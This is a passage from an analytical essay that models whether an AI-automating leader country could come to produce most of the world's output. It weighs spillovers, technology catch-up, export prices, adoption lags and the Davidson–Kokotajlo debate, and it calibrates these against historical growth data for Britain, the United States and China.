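years to reach half = ln(M) / ((1 − φ) × B)

If half of a 16-point boost to growth spills over to followers, the leader's growth advantage is 8 points, and the time it needs to outgrow the rest of the world from a 25% share doubles from 6.9 years to 13.7. Spillover only delays the leader unless the whole boost spills over, in which case every economy's share stays constant.

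*The Global Role of the U.S. Economy* (Kose, Lakatos and colleagues, World Bank, 2017) estimates that when American growth rises by one percentage point, growth a year later is higher by 0.8 points in other advanced economies, 0.6 points in emerging and developing ones, and 0.7 points in the world outside the United States. The estimates use quarterly data from 1998 to 2016 for the euro area, Canada, Japan, Britain and 19 emerging economies.

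The IMF economists Arora and Vamvakidis found effects of similar size in *The Impact of U.S. Economic Growth on the Rest of the World*, where an extra point of American growth added as much as one point abroad in some versions of the analysis. Their *Gauging China's Influence* (2010) found a smaller effect for China, with an extra point of growth adding 0.2 points abroad after three years and 0.4 after five. About 60% of the five-year effect comes through trade, and the rest through channels such as investment, tourism and business confidence.

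Years to reach half of world output with a boost of 16 log points a year:

| Fraction that spills over | Estimate it matches | From 25% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.4 | effect of Chinese growth after five years | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.7 | effect of US growth on the rest of the world | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| 0.8 | effect of US growth on advanced economies | 34.3 | 43.3 |
| 1.0 | highest estimate for US growth | never | never |

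Small differences between the high estimates change the wait a lot. Going from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, adds 11 years to the wait from 25%, which is more than the whole wait without spillovers.

If the leader has only a limited time before followers get the full boost, a modest spillover during that time can keep it below half of world output. Suppose followers get the full boost after ten years. A leader that starts at 25% of world output passes half before then only if less than 31% of its boost spills over. For a leader that starts at 20%, the spillover must be less than 13%.

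### Why the American estimates may mislead

The World Bank's figures describe ordinary ups and downs in growth. When Americans spend more, foreign factories with idle machines and workers can fill the orders within months, but only until that spare capacity is used up. With a spillover of 0.7, a boost of 16 points would add 11 points a year to growth in the rest of the world, which economies that still depend on human workers could not sustain. A forecaster who applies 0.7 for a decade in effect assumes that the followers automate too. Kose and colleagues find that investment abroad rises about twice as much as output, so some of the extra demand creates new capacity, but probably far too little to sustain such growth.

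Some of the measured effect may also come from global shocks rather than from the United States. Kose and colleagues note that business cycles move together partly because such shocks hit many countries at once. If a statistical method doesn't fully separate these shocks from American influence, the estimate is too high.

*How Much Do Trading Partners Matter for Economic Growth?* (Arora and Vamvakidis, 2005), another IMF study, used five-year averages for 101 countries from 1960 to 1999. It found that a country grows 0.8 percentage points faster when its trading partners grow one point faster, or about 0.7 points after allowing for world growth. Idle capacity distorts this estimate less because the averages cover five years. But the estimate is for all of a country's partners speeding up, weighted by how much they buy, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a single leader, which is only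 one of those partners.

The United States buys about 14% of the world's imported goods. If it takes 14% of a typical country's exports, one extra point of American growth raises the average growth of that country's partners by 0.14 points and its own growth by 0.11. The other partners then speed up as well, which helps the country again. If every follower is alike and the full effect is x, then

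x = 0.8 × (0.14 + 0.86x)

which gives x = 0.36. With that fraction, a leader starting at 25% needs 10.7 years, less than a third of the 34 years that it would need if a forecaster used 0.8 directly.

Even 0.4 may be too high for a large and lasting boost. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades. Suppose it would otherwise have grown at 3%. At 0.4, its seven extra points would have added 2.8 points a year to growth everywhere else, nearly all the growth the rest of the world normally has. The estimate may be right for a small change in Chinese growth, but it can't be right for the full seven points. Arora and Vamvakidis also cite a study by Michael Clemens and Jeffrey Williamson of 35 countries from 1869 to 1999, in which trading partners' growth had no significant effect. Spillovers may therefore depend on the open trade of recent decades, which a leader trying to outgrow everyone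 else might restrict.

AI could instead produce larger spillovers than past growth did. If American companies sold AI that ran factories in Germany, as in Davidson's example, much of the extra output would appear abroad immediately. The American government could ban these sales, but Davidson warns in the Forethought essay that a ban would cost the AI companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. The ban would then reduce the leader's boost as well as the fraction that spills over.

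So far the gains from the AI boom have been very uneven. According to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026), growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the top exporters of AI hardware, beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. South Korea grew at an annualised 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%. Growth elsewhere fell short by 0.3 points, partly because of the war in the Middle East. A fixed fraction suits hardware suppliers, whose sales rise with the leader's spending on equipment. For the rest of the world as a whole, the fraction should be an average weighted by output, and it may be close to zero for most countries.

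A forecaster must also avoid subtracting the same spillover twice. The IMF's growth forecasts for the rest of the world already include extra exports of AI hardware, so the formula should add to those forecasts only the spillovers from growth that the IMF has not forecast.

### Copying a fixed fraction of the technology gap

A fixed fraction does not account for how far behind the followers are. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 that a country adopts technology faster the further it is from the frontier, because it has more left to copy. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) sets out the model and tests a variant of it.

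Let R be the leader's level of technology divided by the followers'. If followers close a fraction c of the gap each year, and do no research of their own, then

followers' technology growth = c × (R − 1)

Suppose the leader's technology grows at a rate g. If R is small, followers grow more slowly than g and fall further behind. As R rises they speed up, until they grow as fast as the leader and the gap stops changing. At that point g = c × (R − 1), so the steady gap is

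R = 1 + g/c

With a catch-up rate of 6% a year and growth of 2%, the leader's technology settles at 1.33 times the followers'. If the leader's growth rises to 18%, the ratio eventually settles at 4, three times as large. The followers then grow as fast as the leader again, and the leader's share of world output stops rising.

For a leader to cross, the gap must grow by more than the required multiple M. If the world was in its old steady state when the boost began, this means

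(c + 0.18) / (c + 0.02) > M

or, solving for the catch-up rate,

c < (0.18 − 0.02 × M) / (M − 1)

A leader that starts with a 25% share has M = 3, so it crosses only if c is below 6% a year. With a 20% share, it crosses only if c is below 3.3%. The ratio on the left can't exceed 9, so a country that starts with 10% or less can't cross at any catch-up rate.

| Starting share | Catch-up rate must be below | Ceiling if c is 2% | Ceiling if c is 4% | Ceiling if c is 10% |
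|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.4% | 47% | 39% | 29% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 56% | 48% | 37% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 63% | 55% | 44% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 68% | 61% | 50% |

The starting share matters much more here than it did with a constant growth gap, where starting at 20% instead of 25% delayed the leader by less than two years. The lower share now nearly halves the highest catch-up rate at which the leader can still outgrow the rest of the world, so the result could depend on whether shares are measured at market exchange rates or PPP.

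Spillovers don't much delay a leader that can still reach half. Starting from 25%, it needs 6.9 years without spillovers, 9.0 if c is 2%, 11.3 if c is 4%, and 13.8 if c is 5%. If c is 6%, it approaches half but never reaches it.

These results assume that automation speeds up discovery but not copying. If c rises in proportion to g, then g/c is unchanged, so the gap doesn't widen and the leader's share stays the same, even if the leader grows nine times as fast as before. A much smaller rise in c is enough to keep the leader's share below half. Suppose c was 4% before the boost. To exceed half, a leader that starts with a 25% share needs the gap to grow from 1.5 to more than 4.5, which requires c to stay below 5.1% after the boost. If c had started at 2%, it would have to stay below 3.6%.

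The lead also depends on fast growth continuing. Suppose c is 4% and the leader's share has settled at its ceiling of 55%. If the leader's technology growth then falls back to 2%, the followers still have a large stock of inventions to copy, and at first they keep growing at 18%. The leader loses its majority after about a year and a half. If followers instead receive a fixed fraction of the leader's extra growth, they lose theirs when the leader does, and the leader's share stays where it was.

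### When output doesn't follow technology

The thresholds above assume that output rises one for one with technology. In the version in *Economic Growth Lecture 11* (Acemoglu, 2009), output equals technology multiplied by a constant workforce, with no capital.

Adding capital makes crossing somewhat easier. Suppose machines earn a third of income and every country keeps its stock of machines in proportion to its output. A 1% improvement in technology then raises output by 1.5%, because the extra output pays for more machines. Output growth of 18% therefore needs technology growth of only 12%, and a leader with 25% can cross if c is below 8.5%, instead of 6%. Crossing would be easier still if followers could copy designs but not pay for the machines. Benhabib and Spiegel warn that a country can catch up in productivity without catching up in income, because it also has to attract capital.

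A more serious problem is that growth after full automation might not come from technology. Korinek and Suh's 18% and Binder's yearly doubling both come from reinvesting output in more machines. Followers would have to copy the robots and the AI only once. They could then reinvest as the leader does and grow at the same rate, though from a smaller stock of machines. A fixed lag describes that case better than Nelson and Phelps's equation, which suits growth from a steady stream of new inventions, each of which followers have to learn.

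With a catch-up rate of 6% and the leader growing at 2%, followers reach the leader's present technology after 14 years. If the leader's growth rises to 18%, they take less than 8 years, even though the gap has tripled. A forecast that keeps the old lag would therefore greatly overstate the leader's gain.

### When catch-up weakens with distance

Nelson and Phelps's equation implies oddly fast growth for followers when the gap is large. If c is 5% and the leader's technology is five times the followers', the followers grow at 20% a year. If it is fifty times theirs, they grow at 245%. But a country that far behind might lack the engineers, electricity or suppliers to use what it copies. Benhabib and Spiegel point to work by Susanto Basu and David Weil, who argued that frontier technology may not suit a country whose mix of capital and labour is very different from the leader's.

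Benhabib and Spiegel's alternative lets catch-up weaken with distance:

followers' technology growth = own research + c × (1 − 1/R)

The term in brackets can't exceed one, so copying never adds more than c to the followers' growth. When the leader's technology is five times the followers' and c is 5%, copying adds 4 percentage points a year, compared with 20 in Nelson and Phelps's equation. When the followers' technology is close to the leader's, the two equations give almost the same result.

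The limit on copying means that a fast enough leader can escape. Its technology pulls away for good if

g > c + growth from the followers' own research

If g is lower than the right-hand side, the gap settles at a fixed size, as in Nelson and Phelps's model. If g is higher, the followers' share of world output falls towards zero.

When followers do no research of their own, a leader whose technology grows at 18% escapes if c is below 18%. It can also pass half without escaping if the gap settles at a high enough level. With the same starting assumptions as before, a leader with 25% passes half if c is below 26%, and one with 20% does so if c is below 23%. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the limits were 6% and 3.3%.

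With a catch-up rate of 10%, the leader comes to produce most of the world's output under only one of the two equations. In Nelson and Phelps's model, its share starts at 25% and levels off at 44%. If catch-up instead weakens as followers fall further behind, the leader's share passes 50% after 8.7 years and 90% after 33. In that case, if its technology growth fell back to 2% after twenty years, when it had 75% of world output, it would keep its majority for another 17 years, because followers so far behind would catch up slowly.

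Benhabib and Spiegel tested their version on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They treated the United States as the leader and used average years of schooling to measure a country's ability to innovate and copy. They estimated that a country needed at least 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 the requirement had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

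The result supports the idea that a leader can leave some countries behind, but it is weaker evidence about which version of the equation is right. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated a more general equation with a parameter that equals −1 in Nelson and Phelps's version and 1 in the alternative. Their main estimate was 2.3, and they could rule out values below zero with only 90% confidence. When they measured schooling by its average over the period, they couldn't rule out negative values at the usual significance levels. These figures come from a draft they labelled preliminary.

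The countries that fell behind were also poor ones with very little schooling, not industrial rivals. But the schooling a country needs to keep up depends on how fast the leader's technology grows. Because the estimated equation uses the logarithm of schooling, a ninefold rise in that growth, with nothing else changed, would raise the 1960 requirement from 1.78 years to about 180. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and schooling may matter less once AI can explain a new technology to anyone who wants to copy it. But it does show that past success in keeping up with a leader growing at 2% is little evidence that countries could keep up with one growing at 18%.

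The followers' own research is their best protection against being left behind. Suppose AI let them improve their technology by 10% a year on their own, and copying the leader could add up to another 10 percentage points. If the leader's technology improved by 18% a year, it would level off at five times theirs instead of pulling further ahead indefinitely. A rival with its own advanced AI is therefore much harder to outgrow than a country that only imports it.

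### When the leader's exports get cheaper

Followers can gain from the leader's growth without learning anything from it. If a country produces far more of the goods it exports, it usually has to cut their prices to sell them all. Its customers then get more for their money. In 2002 Daron Acemoglu and Jaume Ventura argued that this effect could stop countries' incomes from diverging even if no technology crossed borders.

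The size of the effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to prices. Suppose that cutting the price of the leader's goods by 1%, relative to everyone else's, raises their relative sales by about 2%. If the leader sells all its output on world markets and that output grows 16 log points a year faster than the rest of the world's, its relative prices must fall by 8 log points a year, so its income grows only 8 log points a year faster. A leader that starts with 25% of world output and income would make half of the world's goods after 6.9 years but need 13.7 years to earn half of the world's income. It would need 9.2 years if sales rose by 4% for each 1% price cut, and its share of income would never change if they rose by only 1%.

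Lower export prices can also slow the leader's production, because it has to sell more goods to pay for each imported machine. Korinek and Suh's 18% equals 0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10, where 0.56 is the share of output invested. If the leader imported all its machines and its export prices halved, each unit of investment would buy half as many. Growth would fall from 18% to

0.56 × 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 4%

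If the leader made half of its machines from its own cheap goods, growth would fall only to 8.7%. If it made all of them that way, growth would stay at 18%, since falling prices for its own goods would cut its costs as much as its revenue.

The next table shows where a leader that starts at 25% ends up in each case if the rest of the world grows at 3% and sales rise 2% for each 1% price cut.

| Machines made at home | Leader's growth after export prices halve | Ceiling on share of physical output | Ceiling on share of income |
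|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 61% | 42% |
| Half | 8.7% | 78% | 52% |
| All | 18% | none | none |

Cheaper exports therefore hold a leader back a lot only if it depends on trade. In Davidson's gradual separation, this effect would fade as the leader replaced its foreign suppliers. Fully automated production would also weaken it if the leader had the ore, energy and chip-making equipment that its machines needed. The ceilings in the first two rows are also somewhat too high, because followers that buy the leader's cheap machines would invest more and grow faster than 3%.

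The leader could keep its prices from falling while it was still trading. An AI company with a monopoly could do this, and a country that exports new kinds of goods has less need to cut prices than one that exports more of the same goods.

Lower prices don't help every follower either. Arora and Vamvakidis note that China's exports directly reduce its partners' net exports, although cheap Chinese goods also let those partners consume and produce more. A country that sells the leader ore or chip-making machines gains from both higher demand for its exports and cheaper imports. A country that makes the same goods as the leader's robots has to match the leader's lower prices. Latham-Proença leaves trade and export prices out of the fixed-lag model and accepts that they could narrow or widen the gap.

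### Choosing between them

Several of these effects would operate at once, but adding them up would double-count some of the gains. An estimate such as the World Bank's 0.7 measures the total effect of American growth abroad, so it already includes some of the gains from cheaper goods and investment. For the first few years, while the leader is still buying foreign equipment, a fixed spillover fraction of no more than about 0.4 seems reasonable. Over a longer period, the result depends more on whether followers can copy technology far ahead of their own and whether the leader still needs their goods.

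What each assumption implies for a leader that starts with 25% and speeds up from 2% to 18% a year:

| How growth spills over | Can the leader pass half? | Does its lead last? |
|---|---|---|
| Followers gain a fixed fraction of its extra growth | Yes, but later, unless the fraction is one | Yes. Its share rises as long as the boost lasts, then stays level |
| Followers close a fixed fraction of the technology gap each year | Only if they close less than 6% a year | Only while its technology keeps growing fast, and its share has a ceiling |
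| Catch-up weakens when the gap is large | Yes, if the catch-up rate is below 26% a year | Below 18% it escapes for good. Between 18% and 26% its share stops at a ceiling above half |
| Its exports get cheaper | In physical output, probably. In income, only if buyers respond strongly or it makes many of its own machines | Its share has a ceiling while it needs imported machines, and none once it makes its own |

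## How fast followers would catch up

The best evidence on how long countries take to adopt new technology is about poor countries. These countries matter least for this calculation, because rich countries and China produce most of the output outside the United States.

### Two centuries of adoption

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied how 25 major technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, spread through 139 countries. For each technology in each country, they fitted a curve of use over time, allowing for the size of the economy. The curves have nearly the same shape everywhere but differ in position. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and the number of years between its invention and its arrival is called the adoption lag. A lower curve means the country uses less of the technology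 even long after it has arrived, which they call a lower intensity of use.

Adoption lags have shrunk everywhere, and fastest in poor countries. According to trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach the West, a group of 17 countries that includes Japan, and 79 years to reach everyone else. For a technology invented in 1983, the figures are 11 and 14 years. The extra wait outside the West fell from about four decades to little more than three years.

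The gap in intensity of use widened over the same period. On the trend line, countries outside the West use a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as the West does, and one from 1983 only 24% as intensively. Comin and Mestieri's overall average of 47% includes the Western countries. Without them, it is about 36%.

In 1820 income per head in the West was 1.9 times as high as elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. Differences in technology adoption account for about three quarters of the increase. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth. A forecast based only on when technologies arrive would therefore miss most of what has kept poor countries behind since 1900. The fixed-lag formula leaves out the possibility that intensity of use stays low indefinitely after a technology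 arrives.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They also find a widening gap in intensity of use for technologies invented before 1990. For later ones the gap narrows, which they take as a sign that digital technology may help poor countries catch up. However, the only later technologies in their data are the mobile networks, which they measure by how many people live within range of a signal. Someone within range may not own a phone, let alone use one to run a business, so the narrowing gap is weak evidence about how robots would spread.

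The estimates also show that heavy equipment spreads much more unevenly than consumer electronics. The table shows how much later each technology arrived in the country at the 90th percentile than in the country at the 10th, with countries ranked from earliest to latest arrival.

| Technology | Years between early and late adopters |
|---|---|
| 4G mobile networks | 5 |
| Personal computers | 6 |
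| Mobile phones | 8 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 17 |
| Wind power | 20 |
| Solar power | 26 |
| Electric arc furnaces | 40 |

Electric cars are an exception. The difference is only two years, but the estimate covers just 21 countries. Some of the delay in solar and wind power was a policy choice, because both were expensive for decades and some governments subsidised them more than others. Still, automated factories have more in common with steelworks and power stations than with phones, so forecasters should be wary of using the shortest lags in the table.

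### Ten years for poor countries

Latham-Proença starts from the adoption lags for recent digital technologies. Comin and Mestieri measure these lags from the date of invention, but he needs the lag from the date when the leader automates, so he uses the difference between early and late adopters. In their estimates, this difference is about six years for the internet and personal computers and eight for mobile phones. He adds a few years because poor countries use technologies less intensively after adopting them, for a total of ten. He also gives substantial weight to 15 or 20 years.

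As a check, he notes that his formula based on machine costs can also give ten years. But he has no measurement of poor countries' cost disadvantage, so the agreement adds little support. The six to eight years is also the gap between the earliest and latest adopters, and the median country got these technologies only three to five years after the earliest. Ten years is therefore a long estimate for the arrival of digital products and perhaps a short one for heavy machinery.

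Latham-Proença has four reasons to expect a delay in poor countries. Machines cost more there, and labour costs less. Poor countries also often lack the reliable electricity, engineers and managers that the machines need, and more of their output comes from physical work, which AI will probably automate later than office work. Low wages alone can make a machine unprofitable. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 if the worker costs $2,000. Comparing wages exaggerates the difference, though. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what an accountant in Seattle earns, but also processes fewer accounts.

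The historical lags come from technologies with ordinary returns, such as tractors and telephones. If automation promised to multiply a country's output, businesses might adopt it sooner. Latham-Proença accepts this for delays caused by weak incentives. Higher returns would help less where electricity or skills are scarce, or where manufacturers sell a limited supply of robots to high-wage countries first.

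Rasmus Andersen's *AGI Growth Atlas* objects that a lag of any fixed length is too optimistic, because many countries never completed earlier transitions. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. Much of the world is still far from making full use of electricity and computers. The few countries that did catch up mostly began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and reinvested what they earned. Machines that do the same work could remove that option.

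Latham-Proença agrees that his assumption is probably too optimistic. Andersen's objection matters a great deal for people in poor countries but much less for the leader's share of world output. In the earlier example with separate lags for China, rich countries and everyone else, the American share stayed below half even if the last group never automated. Incomplete automation could give the leader a majority only if it affected rich countries or China.

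### Europe, Japan and China

Most of the four reasons apply only weakly to rich followers. German and Japanese workers are expensive, their employers can borrow cheaply, and both countries already have many automated factories. If machines were 50% more expensive relative to labour in Germany than in the United States, and their cost halved every three years, Latham-Proença's formula would give a lag of 1.8 years. If they were twice as expensive, the lag would be three years.

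Rich countries have been slow to make full use of computers. *What Explains the ICT Diffusion Gap Between the Major Advanced Countries?* covers the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1981 to 2005, and reports that information technology had spread furthest in the United States. The gap persisted. By 2020, 37% of European firms had not adopted any advanced digital technology, compared with 27% of American firms, according to the European Investment Bank's *Trailing in digital adoption*. The gap was especially large in construction and services.

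Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* reports that output per hour rose by 85% in the United States between 1995 and 2025, but by 29% in the eurozone. Earlier research suggests that the spread of information technology is the most likely explanation for the gap. Measured in log points, the eurozone gained about 41% as much as the United States. If the rest of the world got 41% of a 16-point boost from automation, a leader with 25% of world output would reach 50% in 11.7 years, even if followers automated on the same day as the leader. The 41% is only a rough guide, because it reflects everything that affected productivity in those thirty years, including the euro crisis.

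AI may be opening a similar gap. Alexander Bick and four other economists surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in early 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, and concluded, with caveats, that Europe is falling behind again. The survey suggests that rich countries can have easy access to a technology and still use it unequally, although using a chatbot at work is very different from automating a factory.

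The historical studies do not give a separate lag for China, and its average income is a poor guide. Chinese income per head in 2000 was at the level the United States had reached 106 years earlier, compared with 14 years earlier for France and Japan. Yet by 2024 China was installing more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Lower wages would make automation less urgent in China than in Germany, but China has the suppliers and experience to automate quickly. A lag of one to three years seems a reasonable starting assumption for both China and the rich countries, provided that a forecaster also tests the case where the rich countries never get the full boost.

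### A lag in models and a lag in factories

In AI itself, followers are only months behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so these figures are also a rough guide to how far China trails.

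People in other countries also start using new AI products quickly. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI services at launch, but only about 25% a month later.

Factories could take more than a few months to follow, because each one needs a building, machine tools and a power supply. This is why Binder expects a slow start even for the leader. A model is a file that another country can copy in hours, but the country also needs chips to run it. A country with a tenth as many chips as the leader could have equally good AI and still have only about a tenth as many AI workers, so its intensity of use would be low.

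The lag between released models would also understate the leader's real lead if the leader kept its best AI for its own use. In factories, the order of the countries could reverse, because China already makes and uses more robots than the United States. China might develop AGI six months later and still automate more of its industry in the following two years.

The next table shows how a leader's final share depends on the lag a forecaster uses. In each case, the leader starts with 25%, and every follower has the same lag and eventually gets the same boost.

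| Lag | What it resembles | Share with a boost of 16 log points a year | Share with a boost of 66 log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | open AI models | 26% | 29% |
| 7 months | AI models on cyber tasks, upper end | 27% | 33% |
| 3 years | a rich follower whose machines are twice as expensive relative to labour | 35% | 71% |
| 6 years | late adopters of personal computers | 47% | 95% |
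| 10 years | poor countries in Latham-Proença's central case | 62% | over 99% |

If followers trailed the leader in production by as little as they do in AI models, the leader's share of world output would stay far below half, even if its output doubled every year. A three-year lag would be enough to give the leader a large majority at that growth rate, but not at Korinek and Suh's 18% a year.

### Whether copies would arrive too late

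Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Davidson overestimates how much followers could copy. When a foreign company sells a new product, engineers buy it, take it apart, work out how to make it and set up their own production. This would take people about as long as it does now. If an automated leader was advancing 100 times faster than people can, it would have replaced the product many times before the copy was ready.

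Kokotajlo argued in an earlier post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), that leaks and spying also happen at human speed. (In a soft takeoff, AI improves gradually instead of in a sudden jump.) He now adds that automation would make leaks and spying rarer. Once AI systems did all the sensitive work, a rival would find no employees to bribe or hire away, and the more advanced AI would be better at defending itself against hackers.

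His argument amounts to a simple formula:

age of a copy = ordinary copying time × (leader's speed-up / followers' speed-up)

where the age is in years of progress at today's pace. Suppose copying a machine normally takes three years. If the leader is 100 times faster and the followers are no faster than now, the copy is 300 years out of date. If the followers' AI makes them ten times faster, it is 30 years out of date. If it makes them 100 times faster, it is three years out of date, as it would be today.

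Davidson replied that followers would have capable AI too, either their own or rented from the leader's companies. Copiers also start with more clues than inventors. They may have the machine itself, a digital product to test, or published results, and they at least know that the thing can be done. Davidson therefore sees no reason why AI should speed up inventing more than copying. He also thinks that spies and hackers account for only a small part of the technology that crosses borders, so stopping them would not stop most copying. He expects many of the new machines to be placed abroad for profit, as in his German example.

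Much of the disagreement was about who has AI. Kokotajlo had imagined AI on one side and unaided people on the other. He accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had their own superintelligent workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be very large while AI was rapidly improving itself. He compared it to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. German firms that relied on Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up.

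Davidson and Kokotajlo also agree that much of the production would be abroad and that foreign governments could tax it. Kokotajlo doubts that taxing it would protect them. He points out that colonial powers built factories, mines and railways in Africa and India without giving up their dominance. He also expects the leading company to keep its best AI for itself, so foreign governments could not buy it with their tax revenue. Davidson replies that suppliers such as ASML could bargain for a large part of the gains. Kokotajlo thinks the leading company could buy ASML, steal its data or hire away its suppliers.

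Davidson and Kokotajlo's main remaining disagreement is about timing. Davidson expects software progress to slow down eventually after its initial burst, and followers would then have nearly equal AI. If the build-up of robots and factories still had many years to go, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software burst and the industrial build-up to overlap. He thinks the leader could already have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by the time followers made up a six-month delay. He would give even Israel a chance if it were six months ahead, although he concedes that a rival with ten times as much computing power would probably close the gap quickly.

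A leader with 25% of world output would have to double its productive capacity every 3.8 months to reach half in six months, assuming nobody else's capacity grows. Israel, which produces about half a percent of world output, would have to double its capacity every 24 days. If capacity doubled yearly, a six-month lead would take a country only from 25% to about 32%. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether doubling times below three months would come that early. Both give more than a 5% chance that superintelligent AI designs and builds something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months.

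The present lag between AI models is already close to the six months that Kokotajlo assumes, so the length of the lead is the less doubtful part of his argument. He still needs to show that physical production could double several times before the followers' AI caught up. Followers' copies can also be badly out of date without giving the leader a majority of world output. If followers lag by three years and the boost is 16 log points a year, a leader that starts with 25% of world output ends with 35%.

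Three facts would do much to settle the dispute. One is whether the lag between models grows or shrinks once AI does most AI research. Another is how long the first automated factories take to build an equal number of new ones. The third is whether several companies sell their best AI abroad. If they compete, a German firm could use American AI to copy American machines. A single company that owned both the AI and the machines would have good reason to forbid this. Several companies compete now, which favours Davidson, but they might stop selling their best models if using the models themselves became much more valuable.

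### What a government would have to block

Davidson's Forethought essay describes the many routes a government would have to block to keep technology from leaving the country. If companies sell access to an AI model, foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. Even an announcement can help them. OpenAI introduced its o1 model with a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on a problem, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The government would also have to stop spies and hackers. It would even have to keep every chip, phone and robot away from foreigners who might take it apart, which Davidson considers unrealistic.

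Kokotajlo's argument implies that a very fast leader could leave most of these routes open, because followers could not use what they learned in time. A leader growing at 18% a year could not rely on followers being too slow.

In the earlier example, American AI raises foreign output by $20 trillion a year and American firms keep half of it. Blocking sales would cost those firms $10 trillion a year, almost a third of present American output, and might not even raise the American share of world GDP at first. With a ban, that share would be 25.5%. Without one, it would be 28.8% if the $10 trillion counts as American exports, or 22.1% if all of the extra output counts as foreign. In the first case, the United States would be giving up part of its present share in the hope that slower copying would bring it a larger one later.

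The companies would have strong reasons to resist, and Davidson expects many other Americans to object as well. The policy would make the world poorer, including the United States, and shut out other democracies. He thinks a government might do it anyway if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the state and the economy. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing restrictions on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

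The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications to sell them case by case instead of presuming it would refuse. It kept that presumption for more powerful chips.

These controls have not stopped ideas from crossing borders. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods while the controls were in force. Limits on chips mainly restrict how many AI workers a follower can run, and do less to delay when it gets them. Having fewer AI workers could affect a follower's share of world output more than getting a new model a few months late, because each missing worker means lost production. But the effect would last only until China could make enough good chips of its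 own, and the controls give Chinese firms a strong incentive to do so. The controls also do nothing to slow copying by Europe or Japan, which a country would also have to outgrow to produce most of the world's output by itself.

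## Testing the sum on Britain, the United States and China

No economy has automated yet, but several countries have greatly increased their share of world output. Rearranging the formula gives the average growth gap each one sustained, which is the logarithm of the factor by which its output ratio grew, divided by the number of years.

### Britain from 1500

Britain produced about 1% of world GDP in 1500 and 8% in 1900. The ratio of its output to the rest of the world's therefore rose 8.6-fold, from 1/99, or 0.0101, to 8/92, or 0.0870. The natural logarithm of 8.6 is 2.15, so Britain gained 215 log points on the rest of the world over 400 years, or 0.54 log points a year. At that rate, a country starting at 25% of world GDP would need about 200 years to reach half.

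These figures use estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. In his *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), which measures output at PPP, Britain's share peaked at 9.0% in 1870 and fell to 8.2% by 1913. The gap averaged 0.58 log points a year from 1500 to the 1870 peak. It was about 0.5 until 1820 and 1.2 after that. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the world economy began to speed up only after 1820, so an average from 1500 includes three slow centuries.

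Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth was modest by later standards. Broadberry estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British output per head grew by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. He thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank.

### The other cases

Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives manufacturing shares for 1750 to 1900 that match the estimates of the economic historian Paul Bairoch. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for these shares and for Maddison's figures for three other countries. Both sources give figures only for certain years, so the true peaks may fall between those years.

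| Country and measure | Start | Peak or latest | Years | Growth in output ratio | Implied gap (log points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, GDP | 1.1% (1500) | 9.0% (1870) | 370 | 8.6-fold | 0.6 |
| Britain, manufacturing | 1.9% (1750) | 22.9% (1880) | 130 | 15-fold | 2.1 |
| United States, GDP | 8.8% (1870) | 27.3% (1950) | 80 | 3.9-fold | 1.7 |
| United States, manufacturing | 7.2% (1860) | 23.6% (1900) | 40 | 4.0-fold | 3.5 |
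| Japan, GDP | 3.0% (1950) | 7.8% (1973) | 23 | 2.7-fold | 4.3 |
| China, GDP | 4.6% (1973) | 12.3% (2001) | 28 | 2.9-fold | 3.8 |
| China, GDP, with the IMF's 2026 share | 4.6% (1973) | 19.9% (2026) | 53 | 5.1-fold | 3.1 |

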